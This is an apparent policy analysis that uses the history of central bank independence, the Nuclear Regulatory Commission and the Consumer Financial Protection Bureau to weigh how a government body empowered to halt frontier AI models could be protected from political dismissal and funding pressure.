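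Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, asked whether fear of losing its reputation could make a government keep a promise of low inflation. In their model the government's loss each year is (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ), where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, a measures how much inflation hurts, and b measures how much a surprise helps. Take a = 1 and b = 4, with inflation in percent. A government that decides afresh each year chooses 4 percent. People expect this, so there is no surprise, and the loss is 8. A government that keeps a promise of zero inflation has a loss of 0. If it promises zero, is believed and then chooses 4 percent, it does 8 better that year than if it had kept the promise, but the next year nobody trusts it and its loss is 8. Since governments care somewhat less about next year than about this one, it breaks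 the promise.

Reputation can still support a weaker promise. If the government values next year at 90 percent of this year, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.2 percent. If it values next year at only half of this year, as a politician facing an election might, the lowest is 1.3 percent. Reputation would help a halt body less than it helps a central bank. The Federal Reserve sets interest rates eight times a year, while a halt body might face one serious case every few years, so a broken promise would take much longer to hurt it.

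Suppose a regulator has announced that she will halt any model trained without proper safeguards. The numbers here are invented. A finished model brings a benefit of 5, which the company collects. Safeguards cost the company 2 and lower the expected harm to everyone else from 4 to 1. Society therefore gains 5 − 2 − 1 = 2 with safeguards and 5 − 4 = 1 without them. The company skips the safeguards and finishes the model. Halting it now would leave society with 0, and letting it run leaves society with 1, so a regulator who wants the best for society lets it run. The company skipped the safeguards because it expected this. If it had believed the threat, it would have paid for the safeguards and still kept 3.

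Removal protection does not help this regulator, because she gives way without anyone pressing her. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a remedy for central banks, which was to appoint someone who minds inflation more than society does. Suppose the AI regulator counts harm at one and a half times its true size. She now values the careless model at 5 − 6 = −1, so she would halt it, and the company knows that. She values the careful model at 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so she allows it. But she would also halt a model whose harm of 4 no safeguard could reduce, although society would gain 1 from it. Rogoff found a similar drawback for central banks, where such a banker lowers inflation but lets employment swing too much after a large shock. He concluded that the weight on inflation should be large but finite. In the AI example, a regulator who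 counted harm at more than five times its size would halt even the careful model.

Tenure matters for an appointee who can halt frontier AI models because a President would want to dismiss her the first time she halted one that most people wanted to keep.

Elections create a separate problem. The policymaker in Kydland and Prescott's argument takes the whole future into account, but politicians are often shortsighted. Suppose that continuing a training run brings a benefit of 5 now and an expected harm of 8, of which 2 falls before the next election. Society loses 3, but a politician who counts only what happens before the election sees a gain of 3 and lets the run continue.

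A long term can correct this. Suppose the election is two years away and the other 6 units of harm arrive evenly over the following twelve years. An official who counts only the harm that falls within her own term would halt the run only if she had more than eight years left. A newly appointed official with a 14-year term, like that of a Federal Reserve governor, would halt it, but one with a seven-year term would not. The calculation assumes that she ignores any harm after she leaves office, which is too harsh on most officials, but it shows why central bank terms are much longer than the five or seven years common on other commissions.

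### The parts of an independent central bank

The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, has the strongest legal protection of any large central bank.

| Device | Federal Reserve | European Central Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Long terms | 14 years for governors, 4 for the chair | 8 years for the six executive board members, who cannot serve again; at least 5 for national governors |
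| Own income | Interest on its securities, and fees | Its own capital and budget, separate from the EU's |
| Mandate | Maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates | Price stability first, other goals only if they do not conflict with it |
| Published reasons | Statement after each meeting, minutes three weeks later | Press conference after each meeting, written account about four weeks later |
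| Ban on instructions | None in the statute | The EU treaties forbid officials to take instructions and governments to try to influence them |
| Who can dismiss | The President, for cause | For executive board members, only the EU Court of Justice, at the bank's own request |

The narrow mandate partly substitutes for Rogoff's unusual appointee, because it requires ordinary officials to put one danger ahead of others. Published reasons give outsiders a way to check whether a decision followed from the mandate, which they need because voters cannot dismiss these officials. The ECB's rules are harder to change than the Federal Reserve's, because every member state has to ratify a change to the treaties, whereas Congress can rewrite the Federal Reserve Act with an ordinary law.

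A legislature can choose an independent body's goal and let the body choose how to meet it. The Congressional Research Service's 2007 review of the evidence, *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, describes the economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer's distinction between a bank's freedom to choose its goal and its freedom to choose the means. For example, a legislature can set an inflation target and leave interest rates to the bank. Congress could similarly define which dangers justify halting an AI model, as the FRONTIER Act does with its figures for deaths and damage, and let protected officials decide only whether a particular model meets the definition. This would partly answer the complaint that unelected experts should not choose how much risk a country accepts.

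### Whether independence lowered inflation

Michael Parkin and Robin Bade made the first attempt to measure central bank independence in 1978. They sorted the central banks of 12 rich countries into four types, according to who had the final word on policy, whether government officials sat on the board, and whether the government appointed all its members. Only the most independent type, which consisted of Germany's and Switzerland's banks, had significantly lower inflation. Banks that made their own policy but had boards appointed entirely by the government, such as the Federal Reserve, had no lower inflation than banks under government control (Parkin 2012, *Central Bank Laws and Monetary Policy Outcomes*). An AI commission whose members the President chose would resemble the Federal Reserve. The finding is weak evidence because it rests on two countries, but it gives drafters a reason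 to care about who appoints the members as well as who can dismiss them.

The best-known result comes from Alesina and Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). It found that, across 16 rich countries, those with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, with little difference in growth or unemployment. SUERF's *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023) reports that the correlation between independence and lower inflation was almost perfect for 1955 to 1988, but that researchers have struggled to find a significant effect across all groups of countries and periods.

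The Congressional Research Service points out that the 1993 paper relied on scatter diagrams and did not control for other causes. The paper also averaged two very different periods. Until the early 1970s most of these countries fixed their exchange rates to the dollar, which left their central banks much less room to choose an inflation rate, however independent they were. When Jeffrey Fuhrer reran the comparison in 1997 with the same index, independence alone explained about 8 percent of the variation in inflation, and its effect was no longer significant after he controlled for other economic conditions. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron, also in 1997, found a large effect in 18 high-income countries after controlling for political instability, trade and income. The two studies covered different years, and Campillo and Miron avoided the fixed-rate period by starting in 1973.

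Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored 16 features of central bank law in up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 and combined them into an index from 0 to 1. In the 1980s Germany scored 0.69, the United States 0.48 and Japan 0.18. Among industrial countries, a rise of 0.1 in the index went with about 0.6 percentage points less inflation a year, so the gap between the American and German scores corresponds to a little over one point. In developing countries the legal index had no detectable effect on inflation.

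The most important detail for anyone designing an AI regulator is that the law's effect in industrial countries came from limits on lending to the government, which stop politicians from paying their bills with newly created money. The rules on the governor's appointment, term length and dismissal made no significant contribution. A lending limit forbids what a government under pressure will ask for, so less depends on the governor's courage to refuse. An AI law could do something similar by barring companies from running models above a certain capability until the models pass a test. An official would then have to act to let a model run, and firing her would not release it.

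Later evidence gives tenure rules more support. Garriga (2016) built an index covering about 180 countries from 1970 to 2012, and subsequent work on developing countries with that kind of data linked every part of the legal index to lower inflation. It estimated that stronger independence lowered inflation by 1 to 6 percentage points in most of those countries. The larger sample and the later years, when many more countries had reformed their laws, may explain the difference from earlier findings. Neither result shows how much a dismissal clause achieves by itself, since countries usually adopt several protections together.

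Estimates of the overall effect are surprisingly close. Charles Carlstrom and Timothy Fuerst found in 2009 that a 10-point rise in independence on a 100-point scale lowered inflation by 0.65 percentage points, which is close to the 1992 figure for industrial countries. They credited independence with nearly two-thirds of the fall in inflation in the 1990s. Parkin helped found this research but thinks it has added only modestly to what economists knew thirty years earlier. He is skeptical of the indexes because they add up unlike things with arbitrary weights. Researchers could avoid an index by sorting banks by yes-or-no features, but seven features make 128 possible types, more than the 93 central banks in the largest survey he discusses.

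Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, pooled 59 studies. They found significant publication bias, meaning journals were more likely to print studies with the expected result, but they still found a genuine effect of independence on inflation after allowing for it. An earlier version of the paper noted that the result for rich countries depended on the index and the years chosen. The evidence suggests that independence probably lowers inflation by a modest amount, and that the almost perfect correlation of 1993 greatly exaggerated how much it explains.

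### What a correlation between countries cannot prove

Countries that adopted independent central banks may already have been inclined toward low inflation. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 wanted stable prices, and such a public may get low inflation whatever the central bank's statute provides. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that support from the financial sector helps explain which countries had independent central banks. Bankers who dislike inflation will defend a central bank that fights it. If that is right, copying the statute without the supporters may achieve little. An AI regulator with the power to halt development would be in a worse position, because the richest firms with an interest in its work are the ones it might stop.

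The timing of reforms also makes them look more effective than they are. Romelli followed 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 in *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* and found that governments tended to reform their central banks after high inflation. Inflation often falls after a peak anyway, so some of the improvement after a reform would have happened without it.

Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) found in *When Does Policy Reform Work?* that central bank independence reforms lowered inflation in countries whose institutions already placed moderate constraints on politicians, and had little or no effect elsewhere. Where constraints are strong, policy may already be reasonable, and where they are weak, rulers can ignore the new law. An AI commission might therefore have the least effect in the countries where people most want one.

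Studies of political pressure within a single country avoid some of these problems. The economist Thomas Drechsel collected records of personal contacts between Presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. To separate pressure from ordinary consultation, he used the period when President Richard Nixon pushed the chair, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low before the 1972 election. Drechsel estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, sustained for six months, raises the price level by more than 8 percent with no clear gain in output. The estimate depends heavily on one President and one chair. It is consistent with a wider comparison by Carola Binder, who found in 2018 that on average about a tenth of central banks face political pressure and that this pressure is associated with higher and more persistent inflation.

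Burns kept his job throughout. Nixon did not need to dismiss him, and no removal clause would have recorded the pressure.

### Governors who leave early

Because statutes leave out so much, Cukierman and colleagues also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor. In Argentina the legal term was four years, but governors customarily offered to resign whenever the government or even the finance minister changed. From 1950 to 1989, they lasted about a year on average. Across the sample, the legal length of the term explained only about 7 percent of the variation in turnover.

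In developing countries, the turnover of central bank governors predicted inflation far better than the bank's legal independence did. Replacing the governor every two and a half years instead of every five was associated with money losing about 5.6 percentage points more of its value each year. The association was clearest where governors changed more often than every four years, since a governor who expects to leave before the politicians do has little reason to resist them.

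Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, because an obedient governor may stay for decades and high inflation can itself get a governor fired. Cukierman and colleagues found that high inflation in one decade predicted more turnover in the next, and that high turnover in one decade predicted more inflation in the next. They concluded that the two feed each other. An AI regulator could fall into a similar cycle if a serious accident discredited its members and the President replaced them with weaker ones who allowed more accidents.

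Turkey shows that a central bank's legal independence can be a poor guide to its independence in practice. In the 1980s its central bank law scored 0.46, almost as high as the American law, but its inflation averaged 41 percent a year on the study's logarithmic scale, against 5 percent in the United States. Over the four decades Turkey changed governors three times as often as the United States. The pattern returned in July 2019, when President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed Murat Çetinkaya, who had less than a year of his term left and had kept interest rates at 24 percent. Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, said the governor had not followed instructions to cut them. His successor, Murat Uysal, lowered the rate to 8.25 percent within a year, and Erdoğan removed him too in November 2020 as the lira fell.

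Naci Ağbal then raised the rate from 10.25 to 19 percent. Erdoğan dismissed him on 20 March 2021, two days after the last increase, and the lira briefly lost about 15 percent when markets reopened. His successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, held the rate until September, then cut it to 14 percent by the end of the year, while official inflation rose from about 20 percent to 36 percent. Inflation reached 85.5 percent in October 2022. Energy and food prices rose worldwide that year, but euro area inflation peaked at 10.6 percent.

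Turkish markets fell on the first trading day after Erdoğan dismissed Ağbal. If a President dismissed an official for halting a popular AI model, the developer's shares might rise instead. The risk of a sell-off in bonds and currency gives central bankers an unofficial protection that AI regulators would lack, and it may explain some of the restraint that Presidents have shown toward the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2007 that indexes of central bank independence gave the Federal Reserve lower scores because a President could dismiss its chair from that post, but judged that several such legal weaknesses were unlikely ever to matter in practice.

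The EU Court of Justice protected the governor of Latvia's central bank. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption bureau detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, who had led the bank since 2001, on suspicion of taking a bribe. The authorities released him on bail but barred him from working as governor. He and the ECB both challenged the ban in the EU court, because the euro countries' governors help set interest rates for the whole currency area and the ECB's statute protects them. The statute allows a government to remove a governor only if he no longer meets the conditions for the job or is guilty of serious misconduct.

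Latvia replied that it had only suspended Rimšēvičs during a criminal investigation. The judges ruled on 26 February 2019 that a temporary ban can count as removing a governor from office, since otherwise a government could dismiss one by calling the ban temporary. They found that Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of serious misconduct and annulled the ban. Rimšēvičs could return to his post, and his term ended that December.

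Rimšēvičs had been out of office for about a year. Even so, the judges who reviewed the evidence did not owe their posts to the government that had removed him, a safeguard for an AI regulator that neither Turkish nor American law provides. But the EU judges' decision also put a governor under criminal investigation back in charge of a central bank. They had not ruled on his guilt, and in December 2023 a court in Riga convicted him of bribery at first instance, a charge he denies, and sentenced him to six years in prison. A government that suspected an AI official of taking money from a developer would face the same choice between leaving her in place and giving itself an easy way to remove her.

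### Inflation and AI risk under Tucker's conditions

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets conditions for a democracy to give authority to officials whom politicians cannot direct. Lawmakers should be able to state the goal clearly enough for the public to monitor it. The public's preferences should be reasonably settled, the officials should have tools they can expect to work, and politicians should have real trouble keeping their own promises. Elected politicians should make the large choices about who gains and who loses. AI risk meets the condition about broken promises at least as well as inflation does, since a politician has a reason to relent and must also consider the next election.

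A halt body would lack the measurable goal that many central banks have. Those banks aim for 2 percent inflation, and statistical offices publish a price index every month. A halt body would aim to keep the probability of a disaster low, and nobody publishes that probability. It could use a substitute, such as a model's score on a test of whether it helps people make a pathogen. Several central banks also used a substitute in the 1970s and 1980s, setting targets for the growth of the money supply because they could not control inflation directly. Most dropped the targets after the link between money and inflation became unreliable. A test score could become unreliable faster, because developers can train their models to do well on the test.

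Public preferences are only partly settled. Hardly anyone wants high inflation or an AI system that helps kill thousands of people, but people disagree about what to give up for a small reduction in the AI risk. Monetary policy also involves hard choices, because higher interest rates put some people out of work. But interest rates affect the whole economy, while a halt order may send one company's customers to a particular rival. Tucker's reluctance to leave such choices to unelected officials therefore applies more strongly to halt orders.

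The comparison between AI and central banking is weakest on feedback. A central bank that misjudges inflation usually finds out within a year or two, as does the public. A halt that prevented a disaster looks the same afterwards as a needless one. Approvals are only slightly more informative. Suppose officials approve ten models, each with an independent 1-in-20 chance of causing a disaster. There is about a 60 percent chance that none of them will, in which case the officials' record will look the same as that of officials who took almost no risk.

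Before each release, a halt body could publish a forecast of what the model will be able to do, and outside researchers could compare it with the model's behavior over the following months. That would show whether the officials understand the technology. Learning whether they had halted the right models would take much longer, and a protected official could serve most of a 14-year term before anyone could show that their judgment was poor.

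## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a regulator that can already shut down plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order one company to shut one reactor because its staff think something may go wrong. That is much closer to halting an AI model than a central bank's decisions, which affect a whole economy. The NRC's five commissioners and their staff also license and inspect commercial reactors. A single agency used to both regulate and promote nuclear power, until Congress gave the regulatory authority to the NRC in 1974 and the job of promoting it ended up with the Department of Energy. The FRONTIER Act would give the halt power to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also promotes American industry.

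A commercial reactor cannot start without the NRC's permission, so a new plant stays closed if the commissioners do nothing. Once licensed, a reactor runs until someone orders it to stop. The regulator then has the same difficulty as an official trying to halt a popular AI model that is already on sale.

The 1974 law gave commissioners most of the usual protections. They serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the President may dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. Three members make a quorum. The President chooses the chair from among the members. Industry fees pay for most of the commission's work.

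### The order to shut Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987, a regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) heard that control room operators had been sleeping on duty at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. An investigator interviewed people over the weekend, and according to an internal NRC memo, those interviews established an immediate danger. On 31 March, the NRC ordered the company to shut Unit 3 within 36 hours (NRC, *Shutdown Order Issued Because Licensed Operators Asleep While on Duty*, 1987). Unit 2 was already down for refueling, and the order kept it closed.

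Victor Stello, the head of the NRC's staff, signed the order. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* quotes him as writing that the company "knew or should have known" about its operators, and that the NRC therefore lacked "reasonable assurance" that the plant would run safely. There had been no accident, and Stello did not have to show that one was likely. The order took effect immediately, so the company had to make its case while the plant was shut down.

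This standard is easier for a regulator to meet than the FRONTIER Act's, which requires the Secretary to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". If an AI law required developers to provide reasonable assurance of safety, an official could act on evidence of careless management without predicting a particular disaster. The same wording would make it easier for a President to punish a company he disliked, since a determined search would find careless management in most large organizations.

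Philadelphia Electric tried to win over the regulators. In September 1987 the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked its executives and told them not to expect an early restart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). The following month the NRC put off reviewing the company's reorganization plan because it did not address senior management's failings. By January 1989 the company had changed its shift rotation, planned less comfortable chairs for the control room and taken about 60 reporters around the plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989).

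The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators and a $1.25 million fine for the company, then the largest in the agency's history (Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). In April 1989, two years after the order, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant reopen.

The shutdown cost far more than the fine. According to a chronology by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, which cites a local newspaper, replacement electricity cost an extra $5 million a month. If that rate held for two years, the total was about $120 million, nearly a hundred times the fine. Five million dollars in 1987 is roughly $14 million today. A developer at the bottom of the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends that much on AI in about a day and a half, so an AI company would have far more reason to take its complaint to the White House.

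### The case that the commission was too slow

Trump criticized the NRC in Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorized 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two reactors authorized since then have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC for guarding against the most remote risks without weighing the harms of forgoing nuclear power, including pollution from other energy sources. He added that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so slower reviews bring in more fees.

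People blame a nuclear regulator for an accident at a plant it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for illness caused by a coal plant that kept running because a reactor never opened. Protection from dismissal does not remove this bias toward caution, because officials also care about their reputations. It may also keep an overcautious official in office for years. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by counting the dangers of a model and ignoring the medical research the model would have sped up.

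The order is less persuasive about the NRC's share of the blame. In 2007 the NRC was preparing for at least 20 applications covering 29 reactors. It grew to about 4,000 employees and took nearly four years to license two reactors at Georgia's Vogtle plant, while most of the other applications came to nothing. These figures come from Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the administration. They show that the regulator was slow, but also that the industry dropped many of its own plans.

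Congress had already told the NRC to speed up in the bipartisan ADVANCE Act of 2024, and the commissioners adopted a new mission statement in January 2025. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse quoted the chief executive of TerraPower, a reactor developer, as saying the regulator had been a concern "four or five plus years ago" but had been improving since about then. Much of the change therefore began while commissioners were still protected from removal.

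Trump's order went further than the ADVANCE Act. It told the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. The NRC was to enforce those deadlines by capping the fees it could charge. The order also called for staff cuts and a rewrite of all the NRC's regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in 18. The NRC was to plan its reorganization with a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting operation.

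### A commissioner dismissed by email

Three weeks later, on 13 June 2025, the White House emailed Commissioner Christopher Hanson that his position was "terminated effective immediately". Hanson, a Democrat, had joined the commission in 2020, during Trump's first term, and chaired it under President Biden. Trump had replaced him as chair in January with David Wright, a Republican, as the law allowed. Hanson's term as a commissioner ran until 2029, beyond the end of Trump's presidency. No President had dismissed an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

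The email firing Hanson gave no reason. Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) reports that a White House spokeswoman later said organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". That reason is close to the one Roosevelt gave Humphrey in 1933, and the statute does not list it as a cause for removal. Hanson said that Trump had fired him without cause. The timing suggests a connection with the executive order, but the administration did not cite any vote or safety finding of his.

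The dismissal turned a three-to-two Democratic majority into a tie. Commissioner Annie Caputo, a Republican, then resigned in July, saying she wanted to focus on her family. That left three members, the minimum for a quorum. The Senate confirmed Ho Nieh in November, and Douglas Weaver took office in December. Trump made Nieh chairman in January 2026. By then he had chosen three of the five members, counting Wright, whom he had renominated.

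The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that supports nuclear power, criticized the dismissal, saying that arbitrarily removing commissioners created uncertainty that could delay new plants. Portuondo (2025) reported in *Democrats decry Trump actions at NRC; Republicans shrug* that Republican senators at Wright's renomination hearing were mostly unconcerned about the NRC's independence.

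### What commissioners told the Senate

On 3 September 2025 senators asked the three remaining commissioners whether they could reject an unsafe reactor and keep their jobs. Matthew Marzano, a Democrat, said the NRC would not license a design that failed its standards, but that it was a "possibility" he could be fired for such a decision. Bradley Crowell, also a Democrat, said the administration could fire him "on any given day" and for "reasons unknown". Wright, the third commissioner, did not answer directly but said he would stand by the right decision, according to E&E News' *Dem NRC members warn they could be fired over safety decisions*.

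Wright also described a meeting that spring at which Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, said the NRC would be expected to "rubber-stamp" reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had approved. Wright said he refused and that the department's officials accepted his refusal (Camacho, Portuondo and Behr, 2025, *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*). His account is evidence that the NRC was pressured and that its chairman resisted, but Wright is the only witness quoted and had an interest in appearing firm.

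Crowell went further in May 2026, telling the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works that commissioners now have to think twice before they speak "for fear of being fired", and that this "resonates down to the staff as well" (transcript of *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Nieh said at the same hearing that each commissioner was responsible for his own votes, and that engineers readily told him when they disagreed with a proposal.

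Crowell was talking about what commissioners say, and no commissioner testified at either hearing that fear had changed a vote, though one whose vote had changed out of fear would be unlikely to admit it to a Senate committee. Crowell was still in office more than a year after telling senators he could be fired any day, so public criticism does not always bring dismissal. Marzano also kept his seat after voting against part of a plan to let plant owners run their own exercises against mock attackers, which he thought created a conflict of interest. But the plan went ahead, so his objection did little to hinder the administration.

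### Fewer staff, faster permits and White House review

The NRC's staff fell from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's summary of a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. About 740 people left and 270 joined. Nine in ten departures were resignations or retirements, and the NRC dismissed only four people. Most of the officials and outside parties the GAO interviewed were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety. Crowell was more concerned, because many of the most experienced staff were leaving. He told a House subcommittee in April that the combination of fewer people, more work and shorter deadlines was "unsustainable", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners testify before U.S. House subcommittee* (2026).

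Permits have still come quickly. TerraPower received its construction permit in less than 18 months, nine months ahead of schedule, and in September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after 14 months. Crowell attributes the speed to the NRC mostly reviewing applications one at a time, and he expects trouble when several arrive together. Nieh credits reviewers for ignoring details that do not affect safety, such as a ventilation system they once spent much time on. Either could be right, but frightened commissioners would probably approve permits quickly too.

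The White House now has more ways to influence the NRC's rules. A February 2025 executive order requires the NRC to send its major rules to the White House's regulatory review office before publishing them. The commissioners' votes on these rules are no longer public. A three-member steering committee, including one person on loan to the NRC, oversees the rewrite, and no commissioner attends its meetings. Senator Whitehouse called it a "covert commission within a commission". Nieh replied that it only manages the project and that the commissioners remain free to reject its advice. He said the White House reviewers had so far left the technical content largely intact.

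The NRC's first final rules follow the order, but not on every point. Its October 2026 rule lets applicants reuse test results from Energy and Defense Department reactors. After critics feared this would weaken independent review, the NRC added a section reaffirming that its safety standards had not changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. In November, when it introduced faster hearings, it dropped a proposed limit on people representing themselves or others without a lawyer. It also narrowed the work of its independent safety advisers, who will no longer routinely review license renewals or the NRC's research.

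### After *Slaughter*

The Supreme Court did not rule on the NRC's statute in June 2026, but the commission has the powers that Roberts treated as executive. It writes binding rules, decides disputes in-house, issues orders to companies and fines them. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) includes NRC members among the officials the President can now dismiss at will, and Sotomayor named the NRC in her dissent. A dismissed commissioner could sue, arguing that the Court left her case open, but she would probably lose. The Federal Reserve's historical exception would not protect her, because nuclear regulation began in the 20th century.

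The ruling also weakens staff independence. Stello could sign the Peach Bottom order because the commissioners trusted him to. A President who objected to a similar order today could tell the chairman to withdraw it, replace a chairman who refused, and dismiss any commissioner who voted to keep it in force.

### Safety decisions under at-will removal

No public evidence so far shows that the NRC approved a reactor its staff considered unsafe, or that Trump dismissed anyone for a particular safety decision. There are a few signs that the staff can still say no to something the White House wants. For example, in 2026 the NRC extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee until June 2027 (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026), even though Nieh had called the shortage of American enrichment a national security problem. An incomplete application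 could also explain the delay.

The absence of accidents since Hanson's dismissal is almost no evidence about whether political pressure has made reactors less safe. Suppose each of the roughly 94 American reactors normally has a 1-in-10,000 chance of severe core damage in a year, and that political pressure raised that chance tenfold. There would still be about an 88 percent chance of no such accident in the 17 months from June 2025 to November 2026. Reactors that received construction permits in 2026 have not yet run, so a mistake in approving them might not appear for years.

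Records of decisions would be more useful than accident counts. Researchers could compare, before and after June 2025, how often commissioners overruled the staff, how many inspections found serious faults, and how often engineers filed formal objections. The last two measures would be hard to interpret. Senator Edward Markey says recent changes cut inspection hours by nearly half, and fewer inspections would find fewer faults even if plants were no safer. Engineers might file fewer objections because they agreed with decisions or because they were afraid to object.

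The clearest test would be a decisive vote to shut a plant, or refuse a license, against the President's known wishes. No such vote has come to light since Hanson's dismissal. In May, Whitehouse asked Nieh for a list of how each commissioner voted in every vote since the executive order, and Nieh agreed to provide it. If the committee publishes the list, it would at least show whether the commissioners who say they fear dismissal vote differently from the others.

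## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and independent funding

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the financial crisis, to police mortgages, credit cards, payday loans and debt collection. It had the Federal Reserve fund the Bureau so that Congress would not have to vote on the budget each year. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in May 2024, but nine months later the Bureau's acting director refused to collect the money. The President has been able to dismiss the director at will since *Seila Law* in 2020, so the Bureau is a good test of whether separate funding can protect a regulator whose leader has no removal protection.

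### How the Bureau gets its money

Each quarter the director decides how much the Bureau reasonably needs and asks the Federal Reserve's board for it. The board has to pay, up to a yearly cap. Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2026) sets out the rule, which amounts to this:

cap = p × $4.98 billion × (labor cost index now ÷ labor cost index in 2013)

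Congress set the cap on the bureau's funding as a percentage of $4.98 billion, the amount the Federal Reserve spent on its own operations in 2009, adjusted by an index of pay and benefits for state and local government workers. At 12 percent, the cap was $598 million in fiscal year 2013 and would have reached $823 million in 2025. In July 2025 Congress lowered the percentage to 6.5, which reduced the 2025 cap to $446 million. The 2026 cap was about $467 million, compared with about $862 million under the old percentage.

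This costs taxpayers the same as an ordinary budget, because the Federal Reserve normally hands its surplus to the Treasury, but it gives Congress and the White House less control over the money. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Budget* (2025), the law bars the appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers and exempts the money from apportionment by the White House budget office. The Bureau may also keep and invest whatever it does not spend.

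Separate funding protected the Bureau from congressional inaction, but Congress could still cut the cap by passing a law. It did so through a budget procedure that lets the Senate act by simple majority.

### The 2024 ruling

The Constitution forbids anyone to take money from the Treasury except under "appropriations made by law". Trade associations for payday lenders, trying to overturn a Bureau rule on payday loans, argued that a standing permission to draw money is not an appropriation. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022, but the Supreme Court reversed it by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024).

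Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation is valid if a law identifies a source of public money and authorizes spending it for stated purposes. The Bureau's statute names the Federal Reserve's earnings as the source and the Bureau's duties as the purpose. Thomas added that early Congresses had let the customs service and the Post Office fund themselves from money they collected, without a yearly vote. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected that the Bureau could draw as much as it wanted, up to a high cap, for as long as it existed.

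Thomas's test is easy to meet, and a law that funded an AI commission from developers' fees would probably pass it. A company facing a halt order would still have good reason to challenge the commission's funding, as the payday lenders did, because a win might void the order.

The justices did not decide what the Bureau's statute means by the "combined earnings" of the Federal Reserve. Lenders that the Bureau was suing soon based a new argument on that phrase.

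### A director who would not ask

The Federal Reserve pays what the director requests, so a director can cut off the Bureau's funding by requesting nothing. Mick Mulvaney, an acting director who also ran the White House budget office, requested nothing for one quarter in early 2018. He used the Bureau's savings instead, and they fell by $120 million that year.

Trump dismissed the CFPB's director, Rohit Chopra, early in 2025 and replaced him with Russell Vought, who was also running the White House budget office. Chopra had already collected $494 million for the first half of the fiscal year. A reserve is supposed to carry a regulator through a bad year, but Vought cited the Bureau's as his reason to request no money. He told the Federal Reserve that the savings were "more than sufficient—and are, in fact, excessive". CFPB's *Funds transfer requests* lists no further request between 8 February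 2025 and 9 January 2026. The savings fell from $350 million in April to $115 million at the end of September.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its funding from the Federal Reserve's "earnings". *Whether the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau May Continue to Draw Funds* (2025), a November opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that "earnings" means profits, calculated as revenue minus interest costs. The Federal Reserve made a profit every year from 1915 until 2022, when the interest it paid to banks began to exceed what it earned on its bonds. In 2024 the gap was just over $68 billion. On the opinion's reading, the Bureau therefore had nothing to draw on, and Russell Vought, its acting director, should ask Congress for money.

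Several dictionaries support this reading, and in the 2024 ruling Thomas had described the Bureau's money in passing as "surplus funds". But a year earlier, under Chopra, the Bureau had argued in court that "earnings" means revenue. Its lawyers pointed out that the Federal Reserve Act uses "net earnings" for what remains after costs, and that Congress had wanted a stable source of money after a financial crisis. The defendants in those cases were companies trying to escape the Bureau's lawsuits, and the government adopted their argument after Trump replaced the director.

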